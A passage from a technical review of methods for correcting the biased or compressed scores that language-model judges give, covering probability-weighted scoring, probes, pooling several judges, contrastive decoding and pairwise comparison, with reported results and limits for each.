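To fit it, the analyst first gets the judge's probability for every possible score, either from its output probabilities or by running it many times. The analyst then finds the underlying scores and cut-offs that best reproduce those probabilities. Finally, the analyst fits an ordinal regression that predicts a set of human labels from the judge's underlying scores and the features, which gives β, γ and the human cut-offs.

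Suppose β is 0.5 and each extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the judge's underlying score. The judge's underlying scores are 1.0 for one response and 1.2 for another that is 100 words longer. Subtracting the length bonus and dividing by β gives both a human score of 2.0. Ordinary equating would still score the longer response higher.

Across six judges and two benchmarks, Bridge predicted human ratings more accurately than the judges' raw scores did, and it improved predictions even without any features. But it corrects only for the features that the analyst thinks to include. It also aims to match human preferences rather than quality itself, so if people like long answers as much as the judge does, the judge's bonus for length stays. Maia Polo and colleagues intend this, because removing a preference that people share would widen the gap between the judge's ratings and theirs.

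### Reading scores from the judge's probabilities

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 for each of two responses. For the first response the other 40% is on 5, and for the second it is on 3. The judge will usually give each response a 4, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

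*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines this averaging with a finer scale. The judge scores responses from 1 to 100, and the method converts the average back to the original scale. A judge's separate scores for two responses sometimes conflict with its choice when it is shown both together. The rate of these conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

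Part of this drop is automatic, because tied scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and averages rarely tie. The evidence that the new scores are more accurate is weaker. On the five-point scale, the new score was closer than the ordinary one to the human-checked reference in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge. Training on preferences from the new scores helped somewhat, raising one model's length-adjusted win rate against a standard opponent from 19.1% to 20.5% and another's from 16.8% to 18.5%.

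Implementing the method's formula as printed would compress scores severely, because the formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves. On a scale from 1 to 100, a response certain to score 100 would get about 51, and one certain to score 1 would get about 50. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which avoids this problem.

Girrbach and colleagues compared probability-weighted scores with two other ways of reading a judge's internal state. The first uses the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good, and the second uses a probe trained on the judge's internal activations. The table gives the share of response pairs that each method ordered correctly, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties broken at random.

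| Judge | Ordinary score, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |

For three of the four judges, probability weighting added 4 to 6 points but left their correlations with human and GPT-4 ratings of single responses almost unchanged, at about .6. This would be expected if the gain comes from breaking ties correctly, since small differences between similar responses matter a lot when choosing between them but have little effect on a correlation across responses of widely varying quality.

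Probability weighting can make a judge's rankings worse, as it did for Qwen3 14B. When the judges ranked 22 models' responses to each prompt, weighting raised Llama's rank correlation with a GPT-5-Mini ranking from .30 to .45 but lowered Qwen's from .40 to −.15. Qwen's probe reached .46 when trained on pairs from the same dataset, so the model contained useful information that its output probabilities misrepresented. Developers therefore have to test each judge before relying on its probabilities.

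These methods also have practical limits. Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities, and hardly any expose activations. A probe also needs training pairs. Probability weighting is simplest when the judge gives its score without reasoning first, because after written reasoning the probabilities reflect only that one line of reasoning. The alternative, sampling many replies and averaging their scores, costs many times as much.

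### Pooling judges and subtracting shared habits

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines six judges' full probability distributions before computing a score. A small network weights the judges differently for each text, and the system takes a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. If one judge splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5 and another between 3 and 4, an equally weighted geometric mean puts nearly all the probability on 4, the only score likely under both. However, one judge can also nearly eliminate the right score by giving it a probability near zero.

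Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, the method's average rank correlation with human scores was .383, compared with .304 for the same judges with equal weights and .341 for the best single judge in each case. The gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant, but across 16 combinations it was .039 and significant. On one translation task, the method did much worse than the best single judge, with a correlation of .038 against .141. Keeping only two judges and retraining raised the method's correlation to .165.

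Shared errors limit how much any such panel can help. Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of .78 between the errors of different judges. If the judges had equal error variances, averaging six of them would reduce the error variance by only 19%, compared with 83% if their errors were independent. The network also needs human labels for training. Rank correlations don't show whether the pooled scores are less compressed, and training rewards closeness to the human score, which favors less extreme scores when the pooled judgments are uncertain.

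Contrastive decoding turns shared habits to advantage. Fujinuma noticed that small and large models from one family favour the same digits, and used the small model to cancel the habit. The judge picks the score with the highest value of

log P(large model) − λ × log P(small model)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives a 4 a probability of 50% and a 5 a probability of 40%, while the small model gives them 60% and 20%. With λ at 0.5, the 5 wins, because the small model's fondness for 4 counts against it.

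For Qwen2.5 14B, the average rank correlation over four numberings of a five-point scale rose from .392 to .438. Nearly all the gain came from unusual numberings. The correlation rose from .313 to .426 on the scale from 2 to 6, but barely changed on the ordinary scale from 1 to 5, going from .468 to .470. Llama 3.1 8B gained on the ordinary scale, from .309 to .390, and lost a little on two others. The method requires a second model as a helper, its token probabilities and some human scores for tuning λ. Using Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model as the helper instead of the 3-billion one cut the correlation on the ordinary scale to .282.

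### Asking for comparisons or showing examples

Pairwise judging avoids score compression because the judge compares two responses instead of rating each on a scale. In the best-of-n tests, this helped a great deal with two candidates and less clearly with four. But the number of calls grows quickly with the number of responses. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 calls for four responses and 462 for 22.

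Comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, or call A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Wang and colleagues found such contradictions in 7.2% of sets of four responses with Llama 3.1 70B and in 32.4% with Llama 3.2 3B. Most involved ties. Adding up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both presentation orders, instead of declaring a tie whenever the two verdicts differed, cut the rates to 1.9% and 8.1%. Even perfectly consistent comparisons only show which response is better, not whether an essay deserves to pass.

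Including scored examples in the prompt keeps the absolute scale and doesn't require access to probabilities. On the clock drawings, however, the examples helped GPT-5 much more with top scores than with zeros.

### Matching the correction to the distortion

| Distortion | What can help | What cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| Severity or leniency, with room left on the scale | Mean shift on anchor essays, Rasch severity estimates | Averaging repeated scores from the same judge |
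| Leniency that squeezes good work near the top | Fair averages based on many ratings | Subtracting a constant |
| Central tendency with little noise | Linear or equipercentile equating, anchored thresholds for each judge | Mean shift, a Rasch model with severity only |
| Hedging by a noisy judge | Restoring the slope, for averages over many texts; better evidence, for single scores | Stretching, if the aim is accurate single scores |
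| Ties and ceiling effects | Token probabilities, probes, pairwise comparison | Any conversion of the final score alone |
| Preference for certain digits | Contrastive decoding, a different numbering | Mean shift |
| Bias toward a feature such as length | A model like Bridge that includes the feature | Equating, pooling judges that share the bias |
| Poor ordering of the work | A better judge, or a panel whose errors differ | Equating, fair averages |
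| Errors in the human scores | A second independent rating, a rater model for the humans | More anchor essays with one rating each |
| Narrow scores because the work is similar | No correction needed | Stretching the scores to fill the scale |
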